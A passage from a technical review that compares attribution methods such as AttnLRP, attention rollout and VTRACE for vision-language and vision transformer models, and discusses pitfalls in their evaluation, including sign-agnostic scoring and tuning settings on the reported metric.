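| Qwen3-VL-8B, image only | 0.563 / 0.401 | 0.568 / 0.356 | 0.614 / 0.319 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, image and text | 0.512 / 0.299 | 0.535 / 0.249 | 0.586 / 0.191 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, image only | 0.679 / 0.271 | 0.616 / 0.278 | 0.699 / 0.229 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, image and text | 0.599 / 0.261 | 0.680 / 0.166 | 0.760 / 0.118 |

AttnLRP beats rollout on both models when the ranking includes text. For image patches alone, the two methods have nearly the same insertion score on Qwen, and rollout does clearly better on InternVL. This may be because rollout's inability to separate classes matters less when the explanation is for a whole response, which may discuss much of the image.

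VTRACE leads in every row, mainly because it follows paths through the written reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues kept only direct effects, its insertion score for image and text fell from 0.610 to 0.470. Rollout and AttnLRP average 0.53 and 0.55 over all six benchmarks on the same model. Summing paths also improved IFR, a baseline that traces how information flows between tokens. The researchers did not try summing paths with AttnLRP, so the results do not show that VTRACE's direct effects are better than LRP's. For about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE uses 31 GB of memory and AttnLRP uses 87 GB.

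### Tests that ignore the sign of a score

Yuan et al. and Nishankar et al. both use the absolute values of the scores. This puts AttnLRP at a disadvantage against rollout and VTRACE, whose scores are never negative. Suppose AttnLRP gives three tokens scores of 5, 1 and −4. By absolute value, the third token ranks second, so the tester removes it early. If the −4 is correct, removing that token raises the output, which the test counts as an error.

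Neither study reports results with the scores' signs kept, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could account for part of rollout's strong results on image patches, but it cannot explain why AttnLRP beats gradient times input in the benchmark, because both methods produce negative scores.

### Choosing settings with the measure that reports success

Many of these methods have settings that researchers often choose using the same measure they later use to show that the method works. This can inflate the reported score. If someone tries ten equally good settings with a true score of 0.50, and each measurement has a random error of about 0.02, the best of the ten will score about 0.53 on average. Even with unlimited data, the chosen settings may score well because of a weakness in the measure. This may have happened with the strong gates that raised SaCo but worsened pixel flipping.

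| Study | Settings chosen from results | Data used for the choice | Results on other data or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues | None | – | – |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, cell types | LRP rules for each model | No separate data reported | None reported |
| Yuan and colleagues | γ | The evaluation benchmarks | Other models, same benchmarks |
| Izadi and colleagues | Layers and block size | ImageNet, four large models | Other model sizes and three other datasets |
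| Šula | Gated layers and gate strength | Separate validation images | Test images from the same datasets |

The risk is greater when the reported difference is small. Choosing the better of two LRP versions cannot explain LRP's lead over gradient times input in the cell models, since both versions are far ahead. But that choice could easily affect which version ranks first.

CAAP's results on other datasets give a rough idea of how well its settings transfer. With ViT-B, it led the best competing method by 3.7 points on ImageNet, 3.6 on pictures of pets and 1.0 on pictures of food, but trailed by 0.4 on a set of especially difficult images. The settings still work on new data, but CAAP doesn't always beat the other methods. Differences between the images could also explain the smaller leads.

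VTRACE worked best with γ = 1 on the benchmarks in the main results, and it also did well on InternVL with this value. Its gate on image scores gives it a small advantage, because the gate uses how masking changes the probability of the response, which is nearly what the test measures. The other methods do not get this information. Removing the gate lowers the insertion score for image and text from 0.610 to 0.602.

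Held-out data, such as Šula's test images for feature-gradient gating, protects against choosing settings that fit the random errors of one sample. The test images cannot show whether the settings suit another kind of image, or whether a higher SaCo means a better explanation. A second measure that was not used to choose the settings helps with the question about SaCo, if it does not share SaCo's weaknesses.

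In their experiment on disturbed genes, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated two groups of cells with known links between 128 genes. They developed their analysis on the first group and finalized the procedure before looking at the second, which had half of its links rewired. The results were similar. They also ranked genes using one set of cells and removed them in another. As a separate check, they switched off the input that identifies the disturbed gene. The resulting changes in the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the relevance that LRP had assigned to this input.

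The simulated links are known exactly, but they describe the data, and the model had learned them only partly. Averaged over all genes, its predictions had a larger error than always predicting the average disturbed cell. An attribution faithful to the model would therefore disagree with some of the true links.

Using default settings for every method avoids tuning but can still favour one method over another. In the benchmark, Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B was 1.94, but it was 0.27 when Nishankar and colleagues repeated the measurement on 100 images with a different implementation. AttnLRP scored 0.93, so Grad-CAM is about half as stable as AttnLRP with the first implementation and more than three times as stable with the second.
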